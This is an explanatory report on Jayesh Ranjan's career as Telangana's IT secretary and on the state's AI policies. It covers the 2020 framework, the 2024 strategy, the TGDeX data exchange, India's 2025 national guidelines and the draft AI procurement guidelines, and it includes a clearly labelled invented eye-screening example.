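# Jayesh Ranjan and the Telangana government's rules for responsible AI and AI procurement

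## Jayesh Ranjan, Telangana's IT department and the World Economic Forum

Jayesh Ranjan is an officer of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the permanent corps of senior officials who run India's government departments. For about ten years, until April 2025, he headed the Information Technology, Electronics and Communications (ITE&C) Department of Telangana, a southern Indian state whose capital is Hyderabad. Under him, the department issued an artificial intelligence framework in June 2020 and an AI strategy in September 2024, and drafted guidelines for public bodies that buy AI systems. He also headed the industries department, so he was responsible both for the state's technology rules and for trying to attract technology companies.

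Ranjan's earlier career had little to do with computing. According to his official biography, the Government of Telangana's *Special Chief Secretary*, he entered the IAS in 1992 at the top of that year's national intake and holds degrees in psychology, business management and public management. He spent more than twelve years in rural postings, working on tribal development, natural resources and poverty. He also held posts at Hyderabad's urban development authority and in tourism and industrial promotion. In 2019 the King of Sweden decorated him for promoting Swedish business in India, including IKEA's first Indian store, which opened in Hyderabad. The World Economic Forum's speaker biography, *Jayesh Ranjan*, also lists him as a board member of the company that runs Hyderabad's airport from 2016.

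The date Ranjan took the IT post is uncertain. Suares (2025), in *Ten years on, Telangana’s investment poster boy, Jayesh Ranjan, transitions to CMO*, wrote that he had held it since the formation of the state, which split from Andhra Pradesh in June 2014. But VLSI Conference's *Jayesh Ranjan*, an undated note from his years as secretary, lists his previous job as Commissioner of Industries and managing director of the Telangana State Industrial Infrastructure Corporation. A corporation with that name cannot be older than the state, so Ranjan must have joined the IT department after June 2014, unless the note uses the newer name for an older body. His title there rose with seniority from Secretary to Principal Secretary to Special Chief Secretary.

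The state government moved Ranjan out of the IT department on 27 April 2025, according to The News Minute's *Jayesh Rajan moved out of IT, Smita Sabharwal transferred*. He went to the Chief Minister's Office to run its Industry and Investment Cell and a unit known by the acronym SPEED, which Suares said was meant to approve investments quickly. He also took on tourism, culture and archaeology. On 25 December 2025, the government made him Special Chief Secretary for urban development in the Hyderabad metropolitan area (Telangana Today, 2025). It moved him again on 28 October 2026, to the post of Special Chief Secretary for Environment, Forests, Science and Technology, according to *IAS Officers Including Jayesh Ranjan Transferred* (Srinivas, 2026).

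That post may be his last in government. According to *Telangana transfers 12 IAS officers including Jayesh Ranjan* (2026), by the news agency IANS, Ranjan confirmed the day before the transfer that he had begun to seek voluntary retirement, nearly eleven months early. His normal retirement date is in September 2027. Deccan Chronicle's *Jayesh Ranjan Likely to Opt for Voluntary Retirement* (2026) mentioned speculation about a senior job at an international organisation in the United States, but this had not been officially confirmed.

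### What the secretary decides and what the minister decides

Each department of an Indian state government has two heads. The minister, an elected politician, chooses the policy, takes large decisions to the cabinet and answers for them in the state assembly. The secretary, an IAS officer, advises the minister, has policies drafted, supervises the staff and the budget, and carries out what the politicians have approved. A secretary can stay when the government changes, although the chief minister may transfer them at any time.

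The biographies of Ranjan fit this division. According to the VLSI Conference note, the secretary works "guided by the overall vision" of the IT minister, then K. T. Rama Rao, and has a large part in formulating IT policy, moving government services online and attracting investment. The official biography describes him as developing "policy frameworks" and looking for uses of IT across government. A secretary with those duties very probably shaped the state's AI documents, but his title alone is not enough to separate his ideas from those of his staff, his minister or outside advisers. Only what Ranjan signed or said in his own name therefore counts as his view, and policies the department issued should be attributed to the department.

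In December 2023 the Congress party under A. Revanth Reddy took over from the Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS), the party of Rama Rao. The new government soon began to replace senior officials, with sixteen transfers on 17 December, according to The News Minute's *Telangana's new government transfers 16 IAS officers*. Ranjan kept the IT department, despite what Suares described as his closeness to Rama Rao. As a result, the 2020 framework and the 2024 strategy came from rival parties but the same secretary. Officials may have kept the AI programme going through the election, or the incoming ministers may have found it useful, since both parties wanted to attract technology companies to Hyderabad.

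### The department and its AI bodies

Two bodies do most of the department's work on AI. The Emerging Technologies Wing, a unit of the ITE&C Department, carries out AI policy across the state's other departments. It has to work this way because the agriculture and health departments need tools such as crop forecasts and medical screening, while the IT department seldom does. The state set up the second body, the Telangana AI Mission (T-AIM), with Nasscom, the association of India's technology companies, to carry out its AI plans. Through Nasscom, companies that build and sell software therefore take part in a programme under which the state may become their customer.

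Three people have headed the department since Ranjan left. Sanjay Kumar replaced him in April 2025. N. Sridhar took over in February 2026, as APAC News Network (2026) reported, and also ran the industries and mines departments. In June 2026, the government gave the IT department to Sanjay Jaju in addition to the post of Chief Secretary, the highest in the state's civil service, according to The News Minute's *Sanjay Jaju appointed new Chief Secretary of Telangana*. The table shows the main policy steps and who was in office at the time.

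| Date | Event | Party in government | Senior official at the ITE&C Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The department issues its IT policy | BRS (then under an earlier name) | Jayesh Ranjan |
| June 2020 | The department issues the 2020 framework on AI | BRS (then under an earlier name) | Jayesh Ranjan |
| December 2023 | Congress takes office | Congress | Jayesh Ranjan |
| September 2024 | The department issues the 2024 strategy on AI | Congress | Jayesh Ranjan |
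| February 2025 | The procurement guidelines stand at a "final draft" | Congress | Jayesh Ranjan |
| April 2025 | Ranjan moves to the Chief Minister's Office | Congress | Sanjay Kumar |
| February 2026 | The government reshuffles 45 officers | Congress | N. Sridhar |
| June 2026 | The new Chief Secretary takes charge of IT | Congress | Sanjay Jaju |

The sequence matters most for the procurement guidelines. The department reached a final draft only two months before the secretary in charge left the post, and none of his three successors had led the department during the drafting.

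### Responsible AI and AI procurement

Responsible AI is a loose term for designing, buying and using AI systems so that they treat people fairly, protect personal data and work reliably, and so that an identifiable person or body answers for the harm if they fail. AI procurement is the process by which a public body specifies, assesses, buys and then monitors an AI system. Procurement gives responsible AI practical force, because a principle in a policy document binds a supplier only once it is written into a contract.

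Buying AI differs from buying ordinary software because developers build the two differently. Programmers write the rules of a payroll program, such as the salary for each grade and the age at which an allowance stops, so the buyer can list these rules in the tender and check each one on delivery. An AI system learns most of its behaviour from examples. If a state wants software that grades chillies from photographs, the developer trains it on thousands of pictures of good and bad chillies, and nobody writes a rule for what a bad one looks like. The buyer cannot find out how often the software errs by reading its code, and has to test it on local crops and count the errors.

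Software that grades 95 per cent of samples correctly may still do badly on the one variety that the poorest farmers grow, if the training pictures contained few examples of it. Accuracy can also fall after delivery, even if the program is unchanged, when farmers switch to a new variety or a new disease changes how the fruit looks. So a contract for AI needs separate tests for different groups and checks that continue for as long as the system runs. It also has to settle who may use the data. A supplier that keeps the state's photographs can train its next product on them and sell that product elsewhere. If the state lacks access to the data or the model, it may find it hard to change suppliers.

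### The World Economic Forum's centre in Hyderabad

The World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation that brings politicians and company heads together at Davos each January, has worked with Telangana on health and farming. The centre it set up with the state focuses on a subject other than AI policy. The Forum's work with Telangana is easy to mistake for involvement in the procurement guidelines because it also runs AI policy projects, including a toolkit for governments that buy AI.

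That centre belongs to a network of Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IRs), named after the Forum's phrase for the changes that AI, biotechnology and similar technologies bring about. The centres bring governments, companies, academics and civil society together to write policies for new technologies and test them on a small scale. Governments elsewhere can then adopt the policies that work. The first Indian centre opened in New Delhi on 11 October 2018. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), it started with AI, blockchain and drones, and NITI Aayog, the national government's policy think tank, coordinated the partnership. Its first AI project aimed to widen access to data for uses in education, healthcare and agriculture. Two states joined, Andhra Pradesh and Maharashtra, but Telangana did not. Maharashtra planned to survey farmland with drones.

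Telangana got its own centre under an agreement of 16 January 2023. The World Economic Forum (2023) announced it at Davos as the eighteenth centre in the network, the second in India and the first to focus on healthcare and life sciences. C4IR Telangana is legally an autonomous non-profit organisation, not a state department or a branch of the IT ministry. Its announced fields were genomics, personalised medicine and the manufacture of healthcare products. Jeremy Jurgens signed the agreement for the Forum. Shakthi Nagappan, the head of the state's Life Sciences Foundation, signed for Telangana, which also suggests that the centre was separate from the state's AI programme. Rama Rao, who was minister for both industries and IT, welcomed the agreement as a gain for the state's life sciences sector. The network's Centre for Trustworthy Technology, whose name is closer to responsible AI, is in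 Texas.

The project continued after the government that began it left office. On 16 January 2024, a year to the day after the first agreement, the new chief minister, Revanth Reddy, signed another with the Forum's president, Børge Brende, as The News Minute's *CM Revanth signs agreement with WEF in Davos* reported. The plan kept the same legal form and theme, and Reddy added the aim of bringing better healthcare to villages and small towns.

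The centre opened in Hyderabad on 28 February 2024, the last day of BioAsia, the state's annual life sciences conference. D. Sridhar Babu, the new industries minister, set targets for it that were mostly economic. According to BioSpectrum India's *Telangana unveils World Economic Forum's Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2024), he spoke of more than 10,000 jobs in health technology, support for 20 to 25 young companies, and 10 to 25 new ideas from the centre's registry. He also promised training for nearly 50,000 graduates over five to six years, beginning within a week with courses in medicinal and analytical chemistry. None of these targets concerned how a government department should choose or check an AI system. C4IR Telangana is therefore good evidence of the state's standing with the Forum, but it offers little evidence of expertise in AI procurement.

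### The farm projects

The Forum's agricultural work with Telangana has much more to do with AI. In 2020 the Forum launched an initiative called AI for Agriculture Innovation. After consultations, it identified 30 priority uses of new technology in Indian farming. According to the Forum's *Scaling agritech at the last mile*, Telangana was the first Indian state to adopt the initiative's public-private framework. Under this framework, the government provides policy, administrative help and shared data but does not develop the tools. Private companies invest in the services and bring them to farmers.

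Its main trial was Saagu Baagu ("agricultural progress" in Telugu), a project for chilli growers. The non-profit Digital Green ran it with money from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. More than 7,000 farmers in one district used four services. eTrade for all's *How to make digital transformation of agriculture work. Lessons from Telangana* lists these as advice from AI systems, soil tests, quality tests of the produce and online selling. For the quality tests, AgNext supplied a computer vision system that examines chillies in the field, so that farmers know of defects before negotiating a price. The World Economic Forum's *Scaling Agritech at the Last Mile* (2023) treats farmers' trust as a condition for such services to spread, which is sensible because advice to spray less doesn't help a farmer who is afraid to follow it.

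The state's contribution included two pieces of shared infrastructure, an agricultural data exchange called ADeX and an agritech sandbox. Organisations that hold farm data can use ADeX to share it with those that build services. The sandbox is a controlled setting where companies can try their products before farmers depend on them. Both matter for AI procurement, because a company needs local data to fit its system to local conditions and a government needs somewhere to test the system before it can judge it.

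The reported results are favourable, though the accounts differ in places. The World Economic Forum's *AI for agriculture* credits the project with better yields and incomes for the 7,000 farmers. Krishi Jagran's *Saagu Baagu Project*, a farming trade article, gives figures for an 18-month pilot: 21 per cent more plant growth per acre, 9 per cent less pesticide, 5 per cent less fertiliser and sale prices 8 per cent higher. Deccan Chronicle's *NITI Aayog lauds Telangana's AI booster for agriculture* gives the same fertiliser saving but a price gain of 11 per cent. It puts the extra income at about 66,000 rupees per acre in each crop cycle, enough to double farmers' earnings. Deccan Chronicle gives the starting date as 2021, while the eTrade for all article gives 2022.

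If "plant growth" means the size of the harvest, then 21 per cent more chillies at prices 8 to 11 per cent higher bring in 31 to 34 per cent more money per acre. That would double a farmer's profit only if costs had previously taken about two-thirds of revenue. This is plausible because chilli is expensive to grow, but it means the claim that income doubled depends as much on the record of costs as on the effects of the AI. Chilli prices also vary from season to season, so the higher prices are evidence for the quality tests only if other farmers, selling in the same months without them, got less.

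Telangana expanded Saagu Baagu in October 2023, two months before the change of government. The state aimed to cover five crops and reach 500,000 farmers in ten districts, about seventy times as many as had taken part in the pilot.

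## What Telangana's AI policies promise on ethics and accountability

The Telangana government made most of its promises on ethical AI in two documents, the 2020 framework and the 2024 strategy. Neither is a law, so each binds a company only through a contract, a grant or a licence to use data. When the department wrote that it "will" do something, it made a commitment that others can check later, but when it wrote "may", it kept the choice open.

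### The ethics instruments of 2020

In *Telangana's AI Framework* (2020), the Government of Telangana chose five fields in which to promote AI: healthcare, agriculture, transport, education and law enforcement. Mistakes in some of these fields can harm people's health or deprive them of their liberty. The framework has six parts, and the one on governance, ethics and privacy is two pages long.

Its central promise was a working committee called the AI Ethics Group. Academics from leading institutes would run it, and its members would come from government, global companies, start-ups and bodies such as the World Economic Forum and Nasscom. Companies that sell AI could therefore have helped write the guidelines for it. The list of members included no consumer groups, although the department planned a separate roundtable with consumers on the ethical use of data.

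The group was to write guidelines for each sector on accountability, bias, transparency, privacy, security and safety. The framework does not define these terms. The department described the guidelines as "advisory", so even a finished set would not have been binding until the government adopted it.

The department also promised guidelines for buying AI and said it would consult the group on them. It promised four instruments that would place duties on companies, data providers and officials.

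| Instrument | Who would have to act | What they would do | Missing details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance reports | Companies that use data from the government or its affiliated authorities | Report on their "ethical and appropriate" use of the data | How often, to whom, and who checks the reports |
| Certification of data providers | Departments, research institutions, companies and entrepreneurs that share data | Take part in a certification programme on the ethics of shared data | The criteria, and whether providers without a certificate may share data |
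| Data ethics course | Employees of IT companies that use government datasets | Take a mandatory course | The content, and what happens if they do not take it |
| Training of user agencies | Government staff who operate an AI service | Learn its limits, how to act on its output and when a human must review a decision | Which decisions need review |

None of these duties carries a penalty. An obvious one would have been to withdraw the cheap access to a state data exchange that the department planned to sell companies. The department could also have required the compliance report in the data licence, giving the state a contract to enforce, but the framework includes neither step.

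The duty to file compliance reports is also narrow, because it depends on whose data a company uses. A company that trained a disease-screening system on scans from private hospitals would not have to report to the state, even if public hospitals then used the system on thousands of patients.

The provision on human review comes closest to protecting individuals. Under the 2020 framework, staff training must cover where a human has to review "decisions that produce legal effects concerning individuals", such as stopping someone's pension. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation uses similar words, but it gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. Telangana's framework gives citizens no such right. It only requires training for officials, and the department left the details to the Ethics Group. The commitment to helping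 citizens challenge a decision is weaker still, since the government "may" explore ways to make algorithms interpretable for this purpose.

The department was much more specific about business than about ethics. It wanted AI to contribute $5 billion to the state's IT exports by 2025 and planned to add at least 30,000 people to the AI workforce by the end of 2022. It offered grants of up to 1 million rupees each to as many as ten start-ups a year. The ethics pages contain no deadline or budget. As IT businesses, AI companies would be exempt from routine inspections under seven labour laws and could certify their own compliance. The department would similarly trust companies to write the compliance reports about themselves.

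The ethics provisions are weak evidence of Ranjan's own opinions. Rama Rao signed the opening message as minister, and Ranjan's name appears only among the contact details on the back cover.

### The 2024 strategy

Four years later, *AI-Powered Telangana* assigned the work on ethics to a new body, the Telangana AI Advisory Council. The Council would advise the Chief Minister's Office and bring together senior people from government, industry and academia. The department likened it to the national think tank NITI Aayog. The Council's six tasks are responsible AI, research, data standards and policy, skills, collaboration, and guidance for the AI City, a 200-acre technology district planned for Hyderabad. Unlike the Ethics Group, which would have been led by academics and dealt only with ethics, the Council would have to encourage the use of AI as well as guard against its misuse. The strategy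 does not specify who would chair it.

The strategy does not mention the Ethics Group, the compliance reports, the certification of data providers, the data ethics course or the procurement guidelines, which reached a final draft only five months later. The department neither withdrew these promises nor reported on them. A new party was in government by then, which may explain the fresh start, but Ranjan still headed the department and could have supplied the history of the earlier promises.

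Every department would appoint an AI nodal officer to carry out the Council's plans there. This is a firm commitment, but the officers' job is mainly to spread AI, by preparing their department's data and staff for it and using it to improve services. Their listed duties do not include checking systems for errors, handling complaints or stopping a system that does harm.

The promise on fairness comes near the end, in a chapter on generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. The Government of Telangana referred there to "clear guidelines and frameworks for evaluating AI fairness" but gave no author or date for them. Such a framework would have to specify which groups to compare, which errors to count and how large a gap to tolerate. For disease screening, it might compare the share of sick women the system misses with the share of sick men it misses. The department was a little more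 concrete about language, promising to publish tests for local-language AI that take account of dialects and pronunciation. These tests could show whether a speech system fails people from a particular district.

The targets for using AI are far more specific. The department aimed to improve services for more than 10 million people, over a quarter of the state's population, by the end of 2027. Its list of possible uses includes delivering welfare schemes to 8 million people and screening 7 million for disease. If the screening system were wrong about one person in a hundred, 70,000 people would get a wrong result. The strategy has no target for error rates or for how quickly officials should correct mistakes.

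A second target is to raise the productivity of government officials by more than 20 per cent. The strategy gives the deadline as three years in one place and as the end of 2025, for 200,000 officials, in another. The department planned to measure productivity before and after training the officials. The training has three modules, covering writing, efficient processes and data analysis. The strategy cites a British programme for civil servants that covers ethics and governance, but Telangana's modules include neither subject. They also omit the lessons on AI's limits and on human review that the 2020 framework made compulsory. Under the plans for schools, by contrast, pupils aged 15 to 18 would study bias, transparency, fairness and deepfakes.

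### Ranjan's foreword

Ranjan signed one of the strategy's three forewords, so it can count as his own view. He wrote that the strategy should improve efficiency, reduce costs and bring the benefits of AI to every corner of the state. He gave the most space to local innovation, meaning investment in local talent, regional datasets and applications suited to Telangana's needs. He did not mention bias, privacy, accountability or responsible use.

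Little can be concluded from this omission. The forewords by Revanth Reddy and Sridhar Babu leave out the same subjects, although Reddy wrote about equitable development and the needs of vulnerable communities. Forewords to government strategies are also promotional, and officials other than the signatory often draft them.

Ranjan's argument for local data bears on fairness, because a system trained mostly on English is likely to serve Telugu speakers badly, and better Telugu data would help. But he presented local data as a way to make AI relevant and effective. His foreword is about who benefits from AI, while the 2020 ethics passages were largely about what happens when AI harms someone.

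### What the state had set up by late 2026

It is unclear whether the AI Ethics Group ever met or published anything. It probably did not produce much, because the 2024 strategy does not mention the group, and a department with finished ethics guidelines would have had good reason to build on them.

The AI Advisory Council seems to have made little progress either. The strategy described it as "being set up" in September 2024, but the government does not appear to have announced its members or a first meeting by late 2026. In November 2024, Sridhar Babu promised a nine-member AI advisory council for life sciences, as The Siasat Daily's *Telangana govt to launch AI advisory council for life sciences in 2025* reported. This separate, narrower council was meant to help drug and health companies adopt AI.

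The data exchange, by contrast, is running. Sridhar Babu launched the Telangana Data Exchange (TGDeX) in July 2025, according to News Arena India's *Telangana launches India's first State AI data exchange* (2025). Ranjan had left the department a few months earlier. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore developed the exchange with support from the Emerging Technologies Wing and advice from Japan's development agency, as The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to launch India’s first state-led AI data exchange TGDeX* reported. TGDeX does for other fields what ADeX does for farming.

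TGDeX's *Data Banks*, part of the platform's user guide, sets out three levels of access. Any registered user can download an open dataset at once. Users can read a restricted dataset's description but must send the publisher a brief justification before they can download the files. A private dataset is visible only to its owner. Publishers must belong to an approved organisation, which can be a department, a company or a research institute. TGDeX's *Joining Organisation* gives accountability as the reason for this rule.

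These rules make datasets traceable to their source but involve little independent review. A manager at the publishing organisation must approve each dataset before it appears on the site. According to TGDeX's *Overview*, these managers can be department heads, project leaders or start-up founders, so a founder may approve their own company's data. The site gives each dataset a readiness score for completeness, documentation and cleanliness. The upload form has fields for a licence and a description, but no separate field for whether people consented to the use of their data or how the publisher anonymised it.

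This matters because the guide gives antenatal visits and diagnostic results as examples of what a dataset might contain. Even without names, the date of a visit, a woman's age and her village can be enough to identify her. The 2024 strategy adds to the risk because it gives its top grade for government datasets to records on individual citizens, but it requires those records to comply with national data protection law and promises anonymised data on the exchange.

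TGDeX also differs from the exchange that the department planned in the 2020 framework, under which data providers were supposed to be certified first. Membership of an approved organisation partly substitutes for certification, but it relates to the publisher's identity, not to whether the data meets an ethical standard. The steps for downloading data also do not include a compliance report.

State officials have presented the exchange chiefly as a way to help innovators. T. Ravikiran, who runs the state's electronic services, wrote that it gives start-ups public data and computing power. A first competition for developers led to six priority uses, and workshops across departments produced suggestions for 30 to 35 more. Ravikiran also argued that officials must understand AI's limits to use it responsibly, which is close to the training requirement that the 2024 strategy dropped.

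### The national guidelines of 2025

Like Telangana's promises, India's national AI governance guidelines are voluntary. The country's IT ministry released them on 5 November 2025, according to *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), a notice from the national government's press office, PIB. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras wrote them.

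The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) rest on seven principles: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, systems that users can understand, and safety combined with resilience and sustainability. Most of Telangana's six concerns from 2020 reappear in some form. The main addition is innovation over restraint, the principle that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, all else being equal. Telangana's business targets suggest that the department would have agreed with it.

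The committee concluded that India doesn't need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many of the risks. But it saw some gaps. For instance, software that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, so the committee wanted a review of the law against sex selection. It expected companies to adopt most safeguards voluntarily, and thought regulators might make some of them compulsory as the industry matures. In PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government acknowledges that voluntary frameworks cannot be enforced in law and that it is unclear how developers, deployers and users should share liability.

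The committee relied in part on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament adopted in August 2023. In 2020, Telangana had tied both its certification programme and its data governance rules to pending national legislation of this kind. The Act was still not in force when the committee finished its work. This delay partly excuses the missing certificates, but not the missing Ethics Group, which the state could have set up without Parliament.

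Telangana's 2020 wording on company reporting was stricter than the national advice. Companies that used government data "will be required" to report, whereas the national committee only advised companies to publish transparency reports. But the national advice covers far more companies and would make the reports public. The committee also recommended complaints procedures and a national database of AI incidents. Neither Telangana document has a complaints procedure for people harmed by an AI system.

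The state may try out some of the national ideas at its Telangana AI Innovation Hub. Sridhar Babu announced the hub in November 2025, according to News On AIR's *Telangana Establishes Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub To Boost AI Research And Development* (2025). Officials told Deccan Chronicle that the hub could test transparency reports, algorithm audits and complaints procedures (*Hyderabad To Play Key Role As Test-Bed For India’s ‘Light-Touch’ AI Rules*), but the newspaper still described the hub as a plan.

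The national committee found that officials who buy AI for the government often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate purchases, manage the risks or oversee the systems in use, and it recommended training in procurement. Telangana's three training modules of 2024 would teach officials to write, work and analyse data with AI, but not to judge whether a supplier's system is good enough to buy.

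## The draft guidelines for buying AI systems

The draft procurement guidelines would give officials a procedure for making that judgement. No official text appears to be publicly available, so the best account comes from FAIR Forward, the German government programme on AI that supported the drafting. That account is short, and FAIR Forward, as a partner in the project, has some reason to describe it favourably.

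### From the 2020 promise to a draft

The guidelines began as one short paragraph in the 2020 framework. The Government of Telangana wrote that it "will adopt" procurement guidelines, which "may" encourage explainable AI. It also left open the option of making algorithms interpretable, inside and outside government, to support accountability and contestability.

Explainable AI gives a reason for a particular result. If software marks a pension claim as suspicious, for example, it might show that another claimant uses the same bank account. Interpretability is how far a person can follow the way the whole system turns data into results. A points table with ten rows is easy to interpret, but a neural network with millions of numerical settings is not. Contestability means that the person affected can challenge a result and have it changed. A buyer has to ask for each separately, because a pensioner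 who receives a clear explanation still cannot contest the decision if no official has the power to reverse it.

In 2021 officials from Telangana joined a training programme on AI policy with officials from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. The group founded the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network in Cape Town in March 2022. According to the network's guide to writing AI policy, *The AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024), each participating government chose a topic to study in depth, and Telangana chose procurement because its existing tools for buying IT did not deal with problems specific to AI.

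A two-day workshop in Hyderabad followed on 6 and 7 April 2022. The Indian news outlet Sakshi reported that officials came from more than ten departments and agencies, including the police, the agriculture and forest departments, the road transport authority and a power distribution company. The national IT ministry and NITI Aayog also took part. Ranjan publicly backed the work by giving the keynote address, but that does not show which rules he favoured. Participants discussed biased algorithms, privacy and the need for data that represents local people, using case studies on law enforcement, farming and healthcare. On the second day they reviewed how their departments were buying AI and looked at guidelines from the United Kingdom, the European Union and the World Economic Forum.

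The first draft came out of a workshop with over a dozen departments, probably this one. Experts in policy, law and technology later commented on it at another workshop. The IT department led the project with support from FAIR Forward, which contracted the research organisation Digital Futures Lab. Nasscom represented the technology industry. Anthony and colleagues also list the World Economic Forum, but they do not describe its role or mention C4IR Telangana, the Forum-linked health centre in Hyderabad.

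Some of these organisations had an interest in the outcome. Nasscom's members sell software to governments. FAIR Forward has supported AI projects in Telangana on soil and crop health, according to its *Replication part (5)*. The playbook advises governments to involve marginalised people and to publish their criteria for choosing participants so that no single group captures the process. But none of the organisations it lists behind the Telangana draft represents patients, welfare claimants or farmers.

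### What the draft would require

The draft addresses three main problems: AI systems have a mixed record on accuracy, they can expose personal data, and it is often unclear who is responsible when they cause harm. For example, if software wrongly removes a family from a list for subsidised food, the department may blame the supplier, who may in turn blame the department's data. A contract can settle in advance who corrects such errors and who pays for them.

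A coordinating body, known in India as a nodal agency, and an ethics committee would run the process. The agency would deal with the departments that want to buy AI, and the committee would review the agency's assessments. It is unclear whether this committee would be the AI Ethics Group promised in 2020 or a new body.

The process has four stages: preparation, pre-procurement assessment, procurement, and post-procurement testing and monitoring. Anthony and colleagues give no details of the preparation stage. In the assessment stage, the nodal agency would write a report that defines the problem, sets out the opportunities and assesses the likely impact and risks of using AI. The ethics committee would review this report before the purchase went ahead.

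Suppliers would then submit a technical bid and a financial bid. Under this procedure, officials usually look at the price only if the technical bid passes, so a low price cannot make up for a poor system. State bodies in Telangana already ask for separate bids, as TGSPDCL, a state-owned power distribution company, did in its 2025–26 tender *Design, Development, Implementation and Maintenance of an AI-Based Call Handling System*. The draft's main additions are therefore the assessment before the tender and the tests after it, in which the supplier would submit a proof of concept (a small early version of the system) and the system would go through a sandbox test.

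### An illustration: software for eye screening

The following purchase is an invented illustration of how the four stages might work. None of its figures or limits comes from the draft.

**Preparation.** A health department wants to find eye disease caused by diabetes before patients lose their sight. Its clinics examine 20,000 people with diabetes each year, of whom 2,000 have disease that needs treatment. Health workers currently miss 30 per cent of these patients, or 600 people.

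In the assessment, the nodal agency reports that software that misses 10 per cent of sick patients would find 400 more patients a year. The main risks it identifies are that the software may do badly on photographs from the older cameras in village clinics and that false alarms may overload the hospitals. The ethics committee recommends that the software miss no more than 10 per cent of sick patients overall and no more than 12 per cent at any type of clinic.

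Three suppliers bid. One fails the technical stage because it has no test results from Indian patients, and the department chooses the cheaper of the other two. The contract includes both limits, and the department holds back 40 per cent of the price until the software meets them.

**Testing and monitoring.** The department runs the software on 2,000 stored photographs that doctors have already diagnosed. Of these, 400 show disease.

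| Source of the photographs | Photographs showing disease | Missed by the software | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| City hospitals | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Village clinics | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Total | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The software meets the overall limit but fails badly in the villages. If 500 of the 2,000 sick patients each year went to village clinics, it would miss 125. It also raises a false alarm for 8 per cent of the healthy people in the test (128 of 1,600), which would send 1,440 healthy people to hospital over a year. The supplier retrains the software on more village photographs. In a fresh test it misses 11 per cent of sick village patients and its other error rates stay the same, so the department accepts it.

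Once the software is in use, missed patients are hard to detect because the clinic has sent them home. Doctors therefore recheck 1,000 of the photographs the software cleared. At the error rates in the final tests, they should find about 8 sick patients. If they find 16, the miss rate has probably doubled, and the department needs to find out why.

The department chooses its supplier before the system is tested, which puts it in a weak position if a test goes badly. In the illustration, it can still withhold 40 per cent of the price. Anthony and colleagues do not mention such a payment rule in the draft or say what would happen to a contract if the system failed.

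### Comparison with the World Economic Forum's guidelines

The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* came out in June 2020, the same month as Telangana's framework. The Forum developed it with fellows from the British government's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte and the software company Salesforce. Under both *AI Procurement in a Box* and the Telangana draft, the buyer should define the problem clearly and assess the risks before inviting bids.

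The Forum advises matching checks to risk, with more of them when the data is sensitive, when the system affects vulnerable people or when few humans review its results. An email spam filter would need little scrutiny, while software for policing or social services would need strict rules and thorough testing. The Forum cites as a model a Canadian directive with four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. Anthony and colleagues do not mention such levels in Telangana's draft. If it has none, a chatbot for bus times would need the same report as a system that helps police choose whom to investigate. Officials with many low-risk purchases to process might then treat the report as a formality.

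The World Economic Forum also wants buyers to revisit the risk assessment at each decision point. This is useful because some risks become clear only when the bids arrive, such as when the best system would store patients' records abroad. In Telangana's draft, the ethics committee reviews a report written before the procurement stage, and it is unclear whether the committee would see the purchase again.

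The Forum also says buyers should explain why AI suits the problem and stay open to other solutions. In the eye-screening example, better cameras or a second health worker might find as many patients for less money. Telangana's assessment report could serve the same purpose, but only if the nodal agency is free to conclude that the department should not buy AI.

The Forum also advises governments to secure access to the data that a supplier's system uses and produces. The published summary of Telangana's draft covers privacy but not such access.

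Telangana's draft is more specific than the World Economic Forum's guidelines about who does what, assigning the assessment to one body and the review to another. The Forum wrote for governments in general, so it addressed policy officials, procurement staff, data specialists and suppliers. Telangana's officials would still need practical forms. The Forum's companion workbook includes a risk assessment tool, a tool for specifying and evaluating systems, and case studies.

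### What the draft leaves open

It is not known who could stop a purchase. The ethics committee would review the reports, but it is unclear whether it could block a purchase or only give advice that the department could ignore. The guidelines may also lack legal force, since Anthony and colleagues give procurement guidelines as an example of a voluntary approach to governing AI.

The published account also leaves out whether the state would publish the assessments and test results. If suppliers objected that publication would reveal trade secrets, the state could still publish error rates for each group of users without releasing any code. Doctors or journalists could then compare these rates with what happens in practice.

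The nodal agency might also lack independence. The Emerging Technologies Wing would be an obvious candidate for the role because it already works with every department. However, its job is to spread the use of AI, so it might underestimate the risks of systems it wants departments to adopt. The ethics committee, whose membership is unknown, could correct for this if its members came from outside the government and had time to question the reports.

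It is also unclear whether the guidelines would apply to systems that departments already use, to free trials, or to purchases from start-ups under the state's special rules.

### Routes for start-ups

Those special rules date from an order of 28 April 2018, more than two years before the promise of AI procurement guidelines. The order covers technology in general, so it can apply to AI. According to the Government of Telangana's *Public Procurement Support* (2021), it exempts start-ups from needing a minimum turnover, earlier experience of public procurement or a deposit with their bid. To claim these exemptions, they apply to the Principal Secretary of the IT department, the post that Ranjan then held.

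Start-ups also get a price advantage if they meet the quality and technical requirements. Officials multiply a start-up's price by 0.85 when they compare bids. When price is the only criterion, a start-up that bids 1.1 million rupees is treated as bidding 935,000 and beats an established company that bids 1 million. A start-up can win this way while charging up to about 17.6 per cent more than its rival. This subsidises local companies and does not in itself lower the standard of the product.

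The order also lets a start-up propose a product when the government has not announced a tender. The IT department sets up a Quality Evaluation Committee of product specialists and technologists, which has 30 days to assess the proposal. If it finds the product innovative and unique, the start-up runs a pilot. The committee studies the results and makes a recommendation within 30 days of the pilot's end. If the product is innovative but other companies make something similar, the government publishes the proposal and invites rival offers. The start-up loses the project if it cannot match a better offer.

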